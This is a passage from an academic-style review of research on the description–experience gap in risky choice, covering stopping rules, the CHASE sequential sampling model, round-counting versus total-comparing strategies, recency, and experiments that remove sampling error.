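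Practice has the opposite effect. In the pooled data, people drew about two times fewer per problem in the second half of a session. Kopsacheilis suspects tiredness, while Wulff and colleagues think people become more efficient. The description–experience gap shrank over the course of a session even though people were drawing less, which fits growing efficiency better. Mehlhorn and colleagues also found signs of growing efficiency in an experiment where every problem had one safe and one risky option. When the risky button had so far shown only one outcome, and a poor one, people gave it 43% of their draws in the first two problems and 53% in the last two. They seem to have learned that the button probably had another possible outcome.

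### Looking for missing outcomes

Lejarraga and colleagues found that most people drew more from a button that had shown two different outcomes than from one that had always given the same one. They took this to mean that variation makes people search more. But the extra draws could instead explain the variation, since people who draw more are more likely to see a second outcome.

Mehlhorn and colleagues separated the two possibilities by looking only at trials with at least eight draws. People who had seen both outcomes of the risky option within the first eight draws made a median of 14 draws in total, compared with 16 for those who had seen only one by then. The results were similar for trials with at least 12 draws, and people never drew more after seeing both outcomes, whichever cutoff was used. People seem to keep drawing because they expect a second outcome, and to stop sooner once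 they have found it. Kopsacheilis's results are consistent with this. Participants knew that each deck held two colours, and they drew more from decks in which one colour was rarer, though the relationship was significant only in the group without the history table.

Spektor and Wulff analyzed more than a million draws from this kind of search. They distinguish three things a person may be unsure about: which outcomes an option has (structural uncertainty), how much it pays on average (estimation uncertainty), and whether their own mental arithmetic is right (computational uncertainty). They found that people mostly tried to discover outcomes first. When one of two risky buttons had shown both its outcomes and the other only one, 73.5% of draws went to the button with an outcome still unseen. Only about 5% of people mainly drew from the button that looked better so far.

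People can't see that an outcome is missing, so they must infer it, and some learn to do this from earlier problems. Spektor and Wulff identified 154 people who found four different outcomes in one problem for the first time. Before then, when an outcome was missing, 55% of their draws went to the button that had it. Afterwards, 66% did. Spektor and Wulff also suggest that people who are used to difficult choices may grow suspicious when one looks too easy. They did not test this separately, but if it is right, a large apparent difference would sometimes make people draw more, contrary to the amplification account.

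People usually keep sampling after they have seen every outcome. In problems with four outcomes, they made 38% of their draws after seeing all four. Spektor and Wulff believe that most people go on until they are reasonably sure of the averages. As evidence, they report that in 79% of cases estimation uncertainty was at its lowest when people stopped, and that in 91% a measure that also counted missing outcomes was at its lowest. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because uncertainty tends to fall with every draw and so will often be lowest at the end, whatever made the person stop.

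People don't neglect a rare outcome when they know that it exists and where to find it. Cao and Scheibehenne (2025), in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, showed 145 people charts of a product's star ratings and asked them to estimate the average score. People could click on a rating to see the score of a single review. They gave 11% to 12% of their clicks to a rating that made up 1% of reviews. Part of this excess is unavoidable, because people had only 10 or 20 clicks, and one click out of ten is already 10%. Because the number of clicks was fixed, the experiment shows where people look, not when they stop. The result still suggests that people in the button experiments miss rare events because they don't know the events are there, not because they lack interest in them.

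Some people seem to decide how many draws to take before they start. Spektor and Wulff looked at the last digit of the number of draws in every sample of 11 or more. Totals ending in 0 were the most common, though they would have been the least common if people had had a constant chance of stopping after each draw. People had also divided 44% of these round totals equally between the two buttons, compared with 23% of other even totals. Spektor and Wulff think that round numbers and equal shares make the averages easier to work out. A person who has settled on ten draws from each button will stop at 20, however easy the choice looks by then and whether or not the rare event has appeared.

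## How the stopping rule shapes the sample and the choice

Wulff and colleagues distinguish three stopping rules. Under fixed stopping, a person decides in advance how many draws to make, such as 20. Under random stopping, the search may end after any draw for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, such as a ringing phone. Under optional stopping, the person stops in response to the outcomes, for example because a 32 has just appeared or because one button's outcomes have been sufficiently better than the other's.

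Under fixed stopping, people see a rare event at its true rate on average, although many of them never see it. This is also true under random stopping, which only makes some samples longer than others. Under optional stopping, the length of the sample depends on the outcomes in it, so the average observed rate can also differ from the true rate.

### A search that ends when one button leads by 15

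Suppose one button gives 32 with probability .1 and otherwise 0, and another always gives 3. In each round, a person draws once from each button and then compares the running totals. As soon as one button's total leads by 15 or more, the person stops and chooses that button.

While the gamble yields only zeros, the sure 3 gains three points a round, so it leads by 15 to 0 after five rounds. The chance of five straight zeros is .9⁵, or 59%. Otherwise, a 32 turns up within the first five rounds and puts the gamble at least 17 points ahead, so the first 32 always ends the search.

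| First 32 appears in | Chance | Final totals, gamble and sure 3 | Frequency of 32 in the sample | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10% | 32 and 3 | 100% | Gamble |
| Round 2 | 9% | 32 and 6 | 50% | Gamble |
| Round 3 | 8% | 32 and 9 | 33% | Gamble |
| Round 4 | 7% | 32 and 12 | 25% | Gamble |
| Round 5 | 7% | 32 and 15 | 20% | Gamble |
| None of the five | 59% | 0 and 15 | 0% | Sure 3 |

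Nobody ends up with a frequency near the true 10%. Most people never see the 32, and everyone else sees it at twice its true rate or more. The average frequency across people is 20%, double the true one, because an early 32 cuts off the zeros that would probably have followed. (If everyone pooled their draws, 32s would still make up 10% of them, since the people with the high frequencies contribute few draws.)

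The shortest samples therefore make the gamble look best. Its average is 32 after one round but only 6.4 or 0 after five. Coenen and Gureckis (2021), in *The distorting effects of deciding to stop sampling information*, found this kind of link between a sample's average and its size when people sampled to choose between two options, in a theoretical analysis and two experiments.

In this example, optional stopping distorts the sample without changing the choice. Someone who always drew five rounds and then took the button with the higher total would make the same choice as someone who stopped early, but would need slightly more draws (five rounds instead of an average of 4.1). The size of the required lead matters more to the choice. With a lead of 6, two rounds of zeros end the search, and 81% of people choose the sure 3.

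Optional stopping changes where in the sample the 32 appears. Under fixed stopping it can come in any round, but here it always comes in the last one, and it decides the choice. A researcher who looked only at the first half of each person's draws from the gamble would see only zeros and predict that everyone would choose the sure 3. Among people who sampled for more than one round, that prediction would be right 66% of the time. Predictions from the second half would always be right, so people would seem to have forgotten their early draws, although they counted every one.

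A stopping rule like the one above doesn't explain why almost everyone in the 2004 experiment saw a rare 0 less often than expected. Suppose people alternate between an option that gives 4 with probability .8 and 0 otherwise, and one that always gives 3, and they stop at a lead of 3. About 64% of them then see the 0 less often than expected, which is no more than fixed stopping can produce.

### When the last draw is the rare one

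Soo and Rottman (2018), in *Switch rates do not influence weighting of rare events*, examined how real searches end. They ran one experiment online with 800 people and another in the laboratory with 100 students. In both, participants could stop when they liked after a small minimum number of draws. The table covers only searches in which the participant had seen the rare outcome at least once.

| Last draw before stopping | Chose as if underweighting, online | Chose as if underweighting, laboratory |
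|---|---|---|
| A common outcome | 44% | 55% |
| The rare outcome | 20% | 20% |

People who stopped right after the rare outcome mostly chose as if they gave it too much weight, which fits the worked example. Soo and Rottman's comparison doesn't show whether this was because the outcome came last or because it made up a large share of their sample. Someone who stops at the first 32 has usually seen it at a high rate, so their whole sample also favours the gamble.

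Searches that end on a rare outcome are also too uncommon to reverse the general pattern, because most draws are common outcomes. When people had never seen the rare outcome, they made the choice that counts as underweighting it in 97% of cases online and 96% in the laboratory.

### CHASE, a model of stopping and choosing

The worked example is a simple case of a sequential sampling model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The threshold determines both when the search ends and which option is chosen. *Modeling choice and search in decisions from experience* (Markant, Pleskac and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea to the sampling paradigm with the CHASE model (Choice from Accumulated Samples of Experience). Earlier models predicted what people would choose but not when they would stop. Many used the same distribution to generate the number of draws for every problem.

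Wulff, Markant and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Adaptive Exploration*, give a later version of CHASE that is easier to follow. It has three steps:

1. Valuation. The person turns each outcome x into a subjective value, u(x) = x^α for gains and −λ|x|^α for losses, and multiplies it by an attention weight ω. The parameter α allows large amounts to count for less than their size, and λ allows losses to count for more than gains.
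2. Accumulation. The person adds the result to a running preference P if the draw came from option H, the one with the higher expected value, and subtracts it if the draw came from the other option, L.
3. Threshold. The person stops and chooses H once P reaches θ, or stops and chooses L once P falls to −θ. Otherwise they draw again.

When α and ω are both 1 and θ is 15, this is the same as the worked example, except that the person checks the totals after every draw instead of after every round.

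The 2015 version, which Markant and colleagues fitted to data, is more abstract. With each draw, preference moves one step towards H, moves one step towards L or stays where it is:

P(step towards H) = ½(1 − p_stay)(1 + d)

P(step towards L) = ½(1 − p_stay)(1 − d)

Here p_stay is the probability of no movement, and d, the drift, measures how strongly a typical draw favours H:

d = (V_H − V_L) / (2√σ²).

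V_H and V_L are the two options' values under prospect theory, and σ² is the sum of their variances. A large difference in value speeds up the search, while variable outcomes slow it down. Markant and colleagues calculated the values using a two-parameter weighting function, w(q) = exp(−δ(−ln q)^γ).

### How well CHASE fits

Markant and colleagues used data from the Technion Prediction Tournament, a contest between models of choice. They fitted CHASE to 60 problems, each with a safe and a risky option, and then tested it on 60 new ones. CHASE correctly predicted the majority choice in 94% of the fitted problems and 90% of the new ones. The tournament's winner did so in 83% of the new ones. In the new problems, the correlation between CHASE's predictions and the observed choice percentages was .68, slightly below that of the best models. Unlike those models, CHASE also reproduced the distribution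 of sample sizes.

The fitted threshold was only two steps, and the fitted weighting function gives a .10 chance a weight of about .04, compared with .19 in Tversky and Kahneman's function for described gambles. For the choice between 32 with probability .1 and a sure 3, the model with these values predicts that about 62% of people will take the sure 3. Without the weighting function, it would predict an almost even split. So in this version of CHASE, the underweighting comes from the weighting function rather than from the accumulation and the threshold.

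The drift depends on the true probabilities rather than on what each person drew, so the fitted weighting function also reflects the samples in which the 32 never appeared. The curve therefore doesn't show that people underweighted a 32 they had seen. Markant and colleagues also see the influence of sampling error in it.

Markant and colleagues also fitted CHASE to the two Basel experiments by Hau and colleagues, in which people drew more when the pay was higher. The fitted threshold rose from three steps to five, as one would expect if people want more evidence when more is at stake. People in the better-paid experiment also chose the rare 32 more often, and Markant and colleagues link this to the higher threshold too. But a higher threshold makes people follow the drift more reliably, and in both experiments the drift pointed towards the sure 3, so the higher threshold alone would have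 led people to choose the 32 less often. The change in choices must come from the fitted weight of a .10 chance, which rose from about .015 to .06.

In *Modeling sampling duration in decisions from experience*, Srivastava, Müller-Trede and colleagues object that CHASE relies on payoffs and probabilities that people have yet to discover while they are sampling. They also doubt that a good fit to the distribution of sample sizes reveals much about why a particular person stops. They built a simple model in which the chance of stopping rises steadily with each draw, whatever the outcomes. It matched the distribution closely, but its predictions for individual searches were no better than chance, with correlations between −.04 and .03 in three data sets.

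Srivastava and colleagues then let the outcomes affect the chance of stopping, one draw at a time:

| What affects the chance of stopping | Correlation with actual sample sizes |
|---|---|
| Number of draws only | −.04 to .03 |
| Also the apparent difference in value | .06 to .15 |
| Also sudden changes in the estimated frequency of the higher outcome | .18 to .26 |
| Also whether any outcome is still unseen | .38 to .44 |

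People were slightly more likely to stop when the apparent difference was large, which is some direct support for the idea that people stop searching when a choice looks easy. A sudden change in the estimate, a sign that there was more to learn, kept people drawing and predicted stopping better than the size of the difference did. The model improved most when Srivastava and colleagues held the chance of stopping at its starting value until all three outcomes had appeared, but this used information that participants may not have had. In the tournament data used to fit CHASE, 62% of searches ended before the person had seen every outcome, and 16% ended after two draws.

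### Comparing totals or counting rounds

CHASE takes its weighting function from prospect theory and does not explain where the curve comes from. In *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice*, Hof, Zilker and Pachur (2025) asked whether a similar curve could arise from the way people search and compare, without distortion of probabilities.

In a 2010 study, Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig pointed out that people can draw different conclusions from the same sample. Suppose someone tries two buttons for ten rounds, and one gives a single 32 and nine 0s while the other gives 3 every time. They will prefer the first button if they compare totals, since it leads by 32 to 30, but the second if they count rounds won, since it leads by nine to one. Hills and Hertwig suggested that people who switch often between buttons tend to count rounds, and so underweight rare events even after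 seeing them.

Hof and colleagues turned this into a full model by combining three rules.

The search rule is a single number, ψ, the probability that a person switches to the other button after each draw. At ψ = 1 they switch after every draw, and at ψ = .1 they draw from one button about ten times in a row before switching.

The comparison rule determines how the evidence D builds up. A person who compares totals uses

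D = .01 × (sum of outcomes from A − sum of outcomes from B).

A person who counts rounds uses

D = rounds won by A − rounds won by B.

A round is one uninterrupted run of draws from each button, and the button with the higher average in that round wins it.

The stopping rule is a threshold, as in CHASE. The person chooses A when D reaches θ and B when D falls to −θ.

Hof and colleagues used totals where Hills and Hertwig had used averages. The difference between two averages settles near the true difference in expected value. If that difference is below the threshold for stopping, the search would never end.

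The simulations covered 24 strategies, one for each combination of four switching rates (.1, .4, .7 and 1), three thresholds (1, 2 and 3) and the two comparison rules. Each strategy was run 300 times on each of 60 choices between a safe and a risky option. Most strategies usually needed 25 draws or fewer, which is similar to the number people take.

### Underweighting from counting rounds

Much like participants in the experiments, the simulated people who counted rounds tended to avoid the risky option when its rare outcome was good and choose it when its rare outcome was bad. Both tendencies grew stronger with more switching and, less obviously, with a higher threshold.

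The choice between 32 with probability .1 and a sure 3 shows why a higher threshold doesn't help. If the person alternates, the sure 3 wins 90% of rounds. Treating the count as a random walk gives these results:

| Required lead in rounds | Chance of choosing the sure 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Someone who counts the rounds each button wins learns which button usually pays more, and further draws only make them surer. Raising the 32 to 3,200 would make no difference, because it would still win only one round. Switching less often helps because it makes the rounds longer. With ten draws from each button per round, a single 32 is enough to win the round, and the gamble wins 65% of rounds.

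Hof and colleagues also fitted prospect theory's weighting function to the simulated choices. They used the frequencies each simulated person had seen, which removes simple sampling error from the estimate. The fitted curve still showed underweighting, and showed more when switching was frequent, even though the simulation didn't weight probabilities. Such a curve in real choices therefore doesn't by itself show that people distort the probabilities they have experienced.

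### Overweighting from comparing totals

Simulated people who compared totals chose the option with the higher expected value more often when they switched frequently, and the fitted weights were then close to the true frequencies. When they rarely switched, their choices were close to random, because the option they tried first began building up its total earlier.

In the worked example with a required lead of 15, someone who starts on the sure 3 and draws from it five times in a row reaches that lead and chooses the sure 3 without having tried the gamble. At ψ = .1, the chance of this is .9⁴, or 66%. It seems unlikely that many people decide this way, and the problem comes from adding outcomes instead of averaging them.

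For these strategies the fitted curve showed overweighting, but Hof and colleagues attribute this largely to the fitting method. Simulated people who started on the safe button often saw only one outcome of the risky option, or none. Such samples can't be used to estimate the curve's shape, because the weighting function always gives probabilities of 0 and 1 weights of 0 and 1. The curve therefore depended mostly on those who had started on the risky button and usually chose it, so they appeared to overweight its higher outcome. Over all 60 problems, the simulated people chose the risky option only half the time.

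### Do people who switch more count rounds?

Hof and colleagues selected 5,627 choices between a safe and a risky option with only positive outcomes from the data that Wulff and colleagues had collected. Comparing totals predicted 72% of these choices correctly, and counting rounds predicted 68%. These figures can't show which rule people use, because the two rules predicted different choices in only 1,010 cases.

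In those cases, people who switched more were less likely to choose as if they counted rounds. The slope in a logistic regression was −0.80 (95% interval −1.19 to −0.40), so going from no switching to constant switching cuts the odds of such a choice by a little more than half.

Hills and Hertwig found the opposite in 2010. Hof and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the 2010 study's smaller data set and partly to its use of averages instead of totals. Soo and Rottman report that Hills and Hertwig started with 1,818 choices, but there were only 104 in which the person had seen every outcome and the two rules predicted different choices. A 2017 correction also withdrew one of the study's main results because the link between switching and underweighting was not significant.

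Soo and Rottman looked for the effects in four studies of their own and found none. In one, 100 people drew 20 times from each button, and the samples matched the true probabilities exactly or very closely. Half had to switch buttons after every draw, and half switched only once. The first group chose as if underweighting the rare event in 51% of cases and the second in 46%, a difference that was not significant. The other three studies also tested whether switching was associated with counting rounds. Each had between 182 and 258 usable choices for this test, more than the 2010 study had.

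The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that frequent switching leads people to underweight rare events. Hof and colleagues suggest that people may instead combine the rules sensibly, comparing totals when they switch often and counting rounds when they switch rarely. In the simulations, these combinations most often led to the option with the higher expected value. Their analysis, which they call approximate, is correlational, so it can't show that people choose their rules for this reason. If they are right, people tend to avoid the combination that causes the most underweighting.

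### Why later draws sometimes count for more

In the worked example, the second half of the sample predicted the choice better than the first, although the person forgot nothing. When later outcomes influence a choice more than earlier ones, researchers call it recency, and for years they disagreed about whether it occurs in the sampling paradigm. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of people's draws correctly predicted 75% of choices and the first half 59%. In the Basel replication, the figures were 60% and 58%. Wulff and colleagues list 21 earlier results, of which ten showed recency, nine showed no effect and two showed primacy, a greater influence of early outcomes.

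Wulff and colleagues divided each person's draws into an early and a late part in three different ways, and checked which part better predicted the choice. The late part predicted between 4 and 8 percentage points more choices than the early part when people decided for themselves when to stop, but there was no difference when the experimenter set the number of draws.

Wulff and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for this contrast. When they split the samples from the experimenter-controlled studies into three parts, the early, middle and late parts predicted choices about equally well, at 60% to 62%, so it was not that early and late draws both had extra influence and cancelled each other out. The two halves of these samples also favoured different options at least as often as in the other studies, so the larger samples had not made the halves too similar to tell apart.

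The usual theories of recency don't fit the contrast either. If people forget early draws, recency should be strongest in the longest samples, but the longest samples were mostly in the studies that found no recency. If people adjust a running estimate after each draw and give every new outcome the same weight, recency should appear no matter who ends the search.

Optional stopping is one remaining explanation. If people stop because of what they have just seen, the last draws will tend to agree with the choice, as in the worked example. Wulff and colleagues tested whether this could produce the observed recency by simulating two stopping strategies on the six problems from 2004. People became more likely to stop as the options looked further apart in one strategy, and once they had seen as many outcomes as they expected in the other. Both strategies produced recency of about the observed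 size, but they reproduced only part of the variation between problems and sometimes produced primacy. The simulations therefore show that optional stopping can cause recency, but not that it does in real searches.

Wulff and colleagues also found that, in roughly the last fifth of their draws, people who could stop freely shifted towards the button they would go on to choose. This might mean that a preference was building up to a threshold, but it is weak evidence for optional stopping, because people with a set number of draws also came to favour the button they would choose, starting around the middle of the sequence.

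The other explanation is that people evaluate the options differently when they control the search. Someone who can stop at any time has to decide after each draw whether to continue, so they may keep adjusting a running estimate, which produces recency, whereas someone who must make 100 draws can wait until the end to evaluate the options. This idea comes from work by Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, who found recency only when people had to give a judgement after each new piece of information.

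If people keep only a running estimate, they should struggle to say afterwards how often each outcome appeared. The limited evidence suggests that they can do this reasonably well, at least when researchers pool their answers. This counts somewhat against the running-estimate explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people could keep a running estimate and also remember the frequencies. The evidence is compatible with optional stopping, which assumes nothing about memory. Wulff and colleagues consider neither explanation fully satisfactory and call for experiments that test them against each other.

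## What remains when the sample is accurate

Fox and Hadar explain the gap without changing prospect theory. In their view, people who sample weigh rare events the same way as people who read a description, and choose differently only because small samples give them inaccurate estimates of the probabilities. On this account, people first judge from their draws how likely each outcome is, then weigh that judgment with the usual curve, which overweights rare events. Someone who has seen only zeros from a button judges the chance of a 32 to be zero, and the curve gives a probability of zero no weight.

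Fox and Hadar found a correlation of .97 between the frequencies people had seen and the probabilities they judged (cited in Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022, *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*). They also put the sampled frequencies from the 2004 experiment into prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, and predicted 69% of the individual choices. The Basel team of 2008 repeated the calculation and got 67%.

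However, other rules do about as well. The two-stage account correctly predicted 66% of 732 choices from the three Basel experiments. A rule of choosing the button with the higher sample average predicted 68%, and a rule of choosing the button that had shown the highest single outcome predicted 69%. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the two-stage account's success rate doesn't show that people weight probabilities according to prospect theory's curve.

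A better test is to give people accurate samples. Suppose someone has seen the 32 in exactly 10% of their draws and is choosing between that button and a sure 3. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the gamble is worth .186 × 32^.88 = 3.9 and the sure option 3^.88 = 2.6, so this person should take the gamble. Even a single 32 in 20 draws should be enough, since 5% gets a weight of .13, which makes the gamble worth 2.8. If sampling error explains the entire gap, people with accurate samples should choose as readers do.

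### Removing the sampling error

Researchers have tried several ways of making samples accurate. Wulff and colleagues collected the results, and point out that most of the methods also change something else:

| Method | Remaining gap, in points | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pay | 13 | Many samples still lack the rare event |
| Large compulsory samples | 14.8, 14.8 and 19.8 | People no longer decide when to stop |
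| Compulsory samples that match the true probabilities | 18.7 and 22.7 | People no longer decide when to stop, and draws depend on earlier ones |
| A program that steers freely chosen samples towards the true probabilities | 4.1 and 26.1 | Draws depend on earlier ones |
| Describing one person's sample to another | 4.8 and 10 | Small samples turn into trivial choices |
| Selecting trials in which the sample was accurate | 3.5 | Most of the data drop out |
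| Weighted average | 14.8 | |

The average of 14.8 points is larger than the 9.7 points that Wulff and colleagues found for the gap in general. Many of these experiments used the problems from 2004 or similar ones, where the gap is unusually large to begin with, so the higher average doesn't show that accurate samples widen the gap. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In a 2009 study by Ungemach, Chater and Stewart, the gap was 31 points when people sampled freely and 19 when their samples matched the true probabilities. In Basel, the gap fell from 27 points with ordinary samples to about 15 with 100 compulsory draws. On these figures, sampling error accounts for roughly two fifths of the gap.

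The Basel results also suggest that more draws would not have closed the rest of the gap between experience and description. The median difference between the frequency people saw and the true probability was 10.9 percentage points in the first experiment, 5.0 in the second, with higher pay, and 3.3 in the third, with 100 draws. People chose the option that the rare event favoured in 34%, 46% and 44% of cases, respectively, compared with 59% among people who read descriptions. The more accurate samples in the third experiment therefore did not reduce the gap further. One weakness is that all three experiments used the same comparison group of 110 readers, who took part online.

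Wulff and colleagues list Ungemach and colleagues' procedure as sampling without replacement, while Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, describe it as sampling with replacement. More importantly, as Barron and Ursino point out, participants drew 40 times from each button without knowing that the outcomes matched the true probabilities, so they had no reason to trust their accurate samples fully.

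The lowest and highest figures in the table come from one experiment by Camilleri and Newell. Their program steered each sample towards the true probabilities, but people could still stop when they liked. The gap was 26.1 points. When Camilleri and Newell kept only the trials in which the rare event had appeared at about its true rate, the gap was 3.5 points. This is some of the best evidence for Fox and Hadar's explanation.

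Wulff and colleagues made a similar selection from their much larger pool and came to the opposite conclusion. They kept 3,681 of 41,223 trials and still found a clear gap, which appeared in five of the six problems with at least 40 such trials each. But they selected trials by how often the nonzero outcome appeared, and allowed a margin of 10% of its probability. For a button that gives 4 with probability .8, any frequency from 72% to 88% qualifies, so the rare 0 could have appeared in 12% to 28% of draws. Someone who saw it once in eight draws would count as having an accurate sample. Some sampling error can therefore remain, which may partly explain why the two results differ.

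Selection also changes who is in the data. For a payoff of 32 with probability .1, the smallest sample within Wulff and colleagues' margin has ten draws from that button, more than the usual seven. The selected trials therefore come from more patient people, or from people who happened to stop at the right moment.

### Describing one person's sample to another

A neater method is to pair each sampler with someone who reads a description of their draws, as Hertwig and Pleskac did. Rakow and colleagues had already used this method in 2008 and found that the gap between description and experience shrank from 24 points to about 5. They concluded that the gap reflects the difference between true probabilities and the samples people draw.

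Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010), in *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities*, suspected that this worked only because the samples were small. They gave students 12 choices between a gamble and a sure amount. A written label stated the sure amount, so students had to learn only the gamble from draws. Forty people sampled the gamble and chose after 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 draws. Another 40 saw the same outcomes, but the screen displayed every outcome so far when they chose. A third group of 40 read the true probabilities. In a second study, 40 new people each read percentages calculated from one sampler's draws.

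Averaging Hau and colleagues' figures over the six problems in which winning was rare (probability .1 or .2) and the six in which it was common (.8 or .9) gives:

| Took the gamble | Winning is rare, 5 draws | Winning is rare, 50 draws | Winning is common, 5 draws | Winning is common, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 30% | 35% | 54% | 53% |
| Saw all the outcomes on screen | 34% | 39% | 60% | 65% |
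| Read percentages from a sampler's draws | 35% | 35% | 57% | 33% |
| Read the true probabilities | 46% | 46% | 24% | 24% |

After five draws, samplers and people who read about their samples made similar choices. After 50 draws, the two groups still chose similarly when winning was rare, but when winning was common, samplers took the gamble 20 percentage points more often. In that case the rare event was getting nothing, and it deterred readers much more than samplers. Fox and Hadar's account doesn't predict this difference, since both groups had the same frequencies.

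The agreement after five draws probably comes from the amplification effect, which makes choices from small samples easy. In the typical sample of five, the gamble's average was 1.30 Swiss francs away from the sure amount. After 50 draws the difference was 0.44 francs, and the true difference was only 0.20. When choices are easy, a gap of any kind is likely to be small. Rakow and colleagues' samples had a median of 15 draws across both buttons, so many of their choices were probably easy too.

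The people who could see every outcome on the screen didn't have to remember anything, yet they ended up even further from the readers than the samplers did, so forgetting can't explain why the gap remained in this experiment. Hau and colleagues suggest that the format matters because a row of outcomes leads people to think in counts or averages, while a written percentage leads them to weigh a probability. The results fit this idea, but the experiment didn't test it against others. The pattern in the table comes from splitting the problems after the fact, with 40 people in each group, so the 20-point figure is only a rough estimate.

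Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, made a similar comparison with 20 language models and 360 people. Each model or person got either stated probabilities or a complete list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, so none of them had to search or decide when to stop. The format changed the choices of models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, only modestly, but it changed those of conversational models a great deal. With a list of outcomes, the leading commercial models moved away from maximizing the expected payoff, whereas people moved slightly towards it. Format can therefore affect choices even without search, although the lists were not always accurate. In the paper's example, a 70% chance of $100 becomes a list in which $100 appears 15 times out of 20, or 75%. The experiment also used only three basic pairs of gambles.

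### Showing people every possible outcome

Even an accurate sample leaves a person unsure of the odds, and many people dislike betting on odds they don't know. This dislike, called ambiguity aversion, could produce a gap even if the person weighs probabilities in the usual way. Experimenters can remove this uncertainty by letting people see everything the computer could draw.

Barron and Ursino tested 121 students using boxes of 100 balls. For each student, they first used described gambles to find a prize X that made two options about equally attractive, for instance X with probability .9 and $40 with probability .1. This removed most of the effect of differences in people's general taste for risk. They then took 2 cents off X and offered the choice again. Some students read the probabilities. Others drew every ball from both boxes, one at a time, so their samples were accurate, and the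 computer then refilled the boxes for the draw that counted. The readers chose the riskier option 56% of the time and the samplers 38%.

The samplers had exact information and knew it, and most kept a written tally. Sampling error and unknown odds therefore can't explain much of the 18-point difference. Barron and Ursino acknowledge a weakness in the design. Everyone's starting point came from described gambles, so it is a good measure of indifference for the readers but a less certain one for the samplers.

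Cubitt and colleagues tried to measure several possible causes separately. They randomly assigned 198 people to five groups and asked them to value gambles based on decks of coloured cards. One group read the percentages. A second group saw all 40 cards in the deck, knew these were the whole deck, and had a table of the cards in front of them when they chose. Each of the other three groups lacked something the second group had. One had no table and had to rely on memory. Another had the table but didn't know that the 40 cards were the whole deck. The last had the table but saw only 18 cards, which couldn't match the true proportions.

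Cubitt and colleagues first counted how often people chose as if they overweighted the rare event. Readers did so 9.35 percentage points more often than the four sampling groups combined, which is very close to the average gap in Wulff and colleagues' review. The format, the lack of a table and the doubt about the deck each had an effect in the expected direction, but none of these effects was statistically significant. Only seeing the rare event too seldom had a significant effect.

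This supports Fox and Hadar, though not firmly, because an experiment with about 40 people per group could easily miss a moderate effect. The gap between readers and people who saw the whole deck but had no table was slightly larger than the average in the literature, but it was not significant. Barron and Ursino's samplers were in a similar position, except that they had notes, and the gap in that experiment was significant. The two results are compatible with a real but moderate gap that remains when the sample is perfect.

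### Judging a rare event correctly and still neglecting it

Fox and Hadar considered another way their account could still hold. People might see a rare event at the right rate but remember it as rarer than it was. The curve would then be applied to a probability that was too low, and the choice would look as if they had underweighted the event.

The Basel team could check this against people's estimates of what they had seen. In the experiment with 100 draws, these estimates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. People slightly overestimated how often rare outcomes had appeared and slightly underestimated common ones. Overestimating rare outcomes should give them more influence on the choice, yet the gap was still about 15 points. Ungemach and colleagues also found a gap, even though people in their study judged the frequencies accurately. Barron and Ursino found that people making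 repeated paid choices overestimated how often rare events occurred, yet appeared to underweight them.

The overestimates don't necessarily mean that the typical person believed the rare event was more common than it was. Nobody can guess below zero, so careless answers about a rare event tend to be too high. But the estimates are clear evidence against the idea that people had forgotten the event or thought it negligible, even though they then chose as if it hardly mattered.

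One reason may be that people don't use the frequencies when they choose. Hertwig and Pleskac proposed the natural-mean heuristic, in which a person adds up the outcomes from each button, divides by the number of draws, and takes the button with the higher average. The heuristic requires no probabilities, and it fits a difference that Wulff and colleagues found. When people had sampled every outcome, a median of 66% of their choices went to the button with the higher average in their sample. People who read descriptions chose the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time.

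Averaging alone doesn't make anyone underweight a rare event, though. If everyone in the 100-draw experiment had drawn 50 times from the button with the 32 and chosen by the averages, about 57% would have seen five or more 32s, enough to put that button's average above 3, and preferred it to the sure 3. Only 40% chose it, so people seem to have given the 32 less weight than their own samples warranted.

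Choosing a sure 3 over a 10% chance of 32 doesn't prove underweighting, even when the sample is accurate, because people may value 32 at less than 32 times as much as 1. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function, someone who has seen the 32 in exactly 10% of draws and gives it a weight of exactly .10 values the gamble at 2.1 and the sure 3 at 2.6. This person takes the 3 without underweighting the 32. To measure the weight people give to a rare event, researchers must separate it from the value people place on the money.

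### Estimating weights from experience

Aydogan and Gao did this in two steps with 89 students in Rotterdam. They first measured how much each person valued different sums. A participant might have a 33% chance of €24 and otherwise €17, and the computer searched for a prize x₁ that made a 33% chance of x₁ and otherwise €9 equally good. If w is the unknown weight of the 33% chance and U is the value of a sum, then

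w × [U(x₁) − U(24)] = (1 − w) × [U(17) − U(9)].

They then replaced the €24 with x₁ and searched for the next prize, x₂. The right-hand side of the equation stays the same, so the step from x₁ to x₂ must be worth as much to this person as the step from €24 to x₁. Repeating this gives a series of equally valuable steps whatever w is, so the method measures the value of money without assuming anything about how people weigh probabilities.

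In the second step, participants chose between a gamble on two of these prizes and a sure amount. Aydogan and Gao calculated the sure amount so that someone who gave each probability its true weight would find the two options equally good. A participant who took the gamble had given the better prize more weight than its probability, and one who took the sure amount had given it less. Half of the participants read the contents of two urns with 20 balls each. The others drew every ball from both urns and could take notes.

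The samplers overweighted rare events significantly less than the readers did, but they did not show the opposite pattern. To summarize the choices, Aydogan and Gao fitted a curve with two parameters:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If γ is below 1, the curve has prospect theory's usual shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. If it is above 1, the shape is reversed, as underweighting of rare events would require. The parameter δ raises or lowers the whole curve. The average γ was .43 for readers and .61 for samplers, although the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. The fitted curves give these weights:

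| Rare event | Weight from description | Weight from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the better prize, probability .05 | .10 | .05 |
| Winning the better prize, probability .10 | .14 | .08 |
| Missing the better prize, probability .10 | .49 | .44 |

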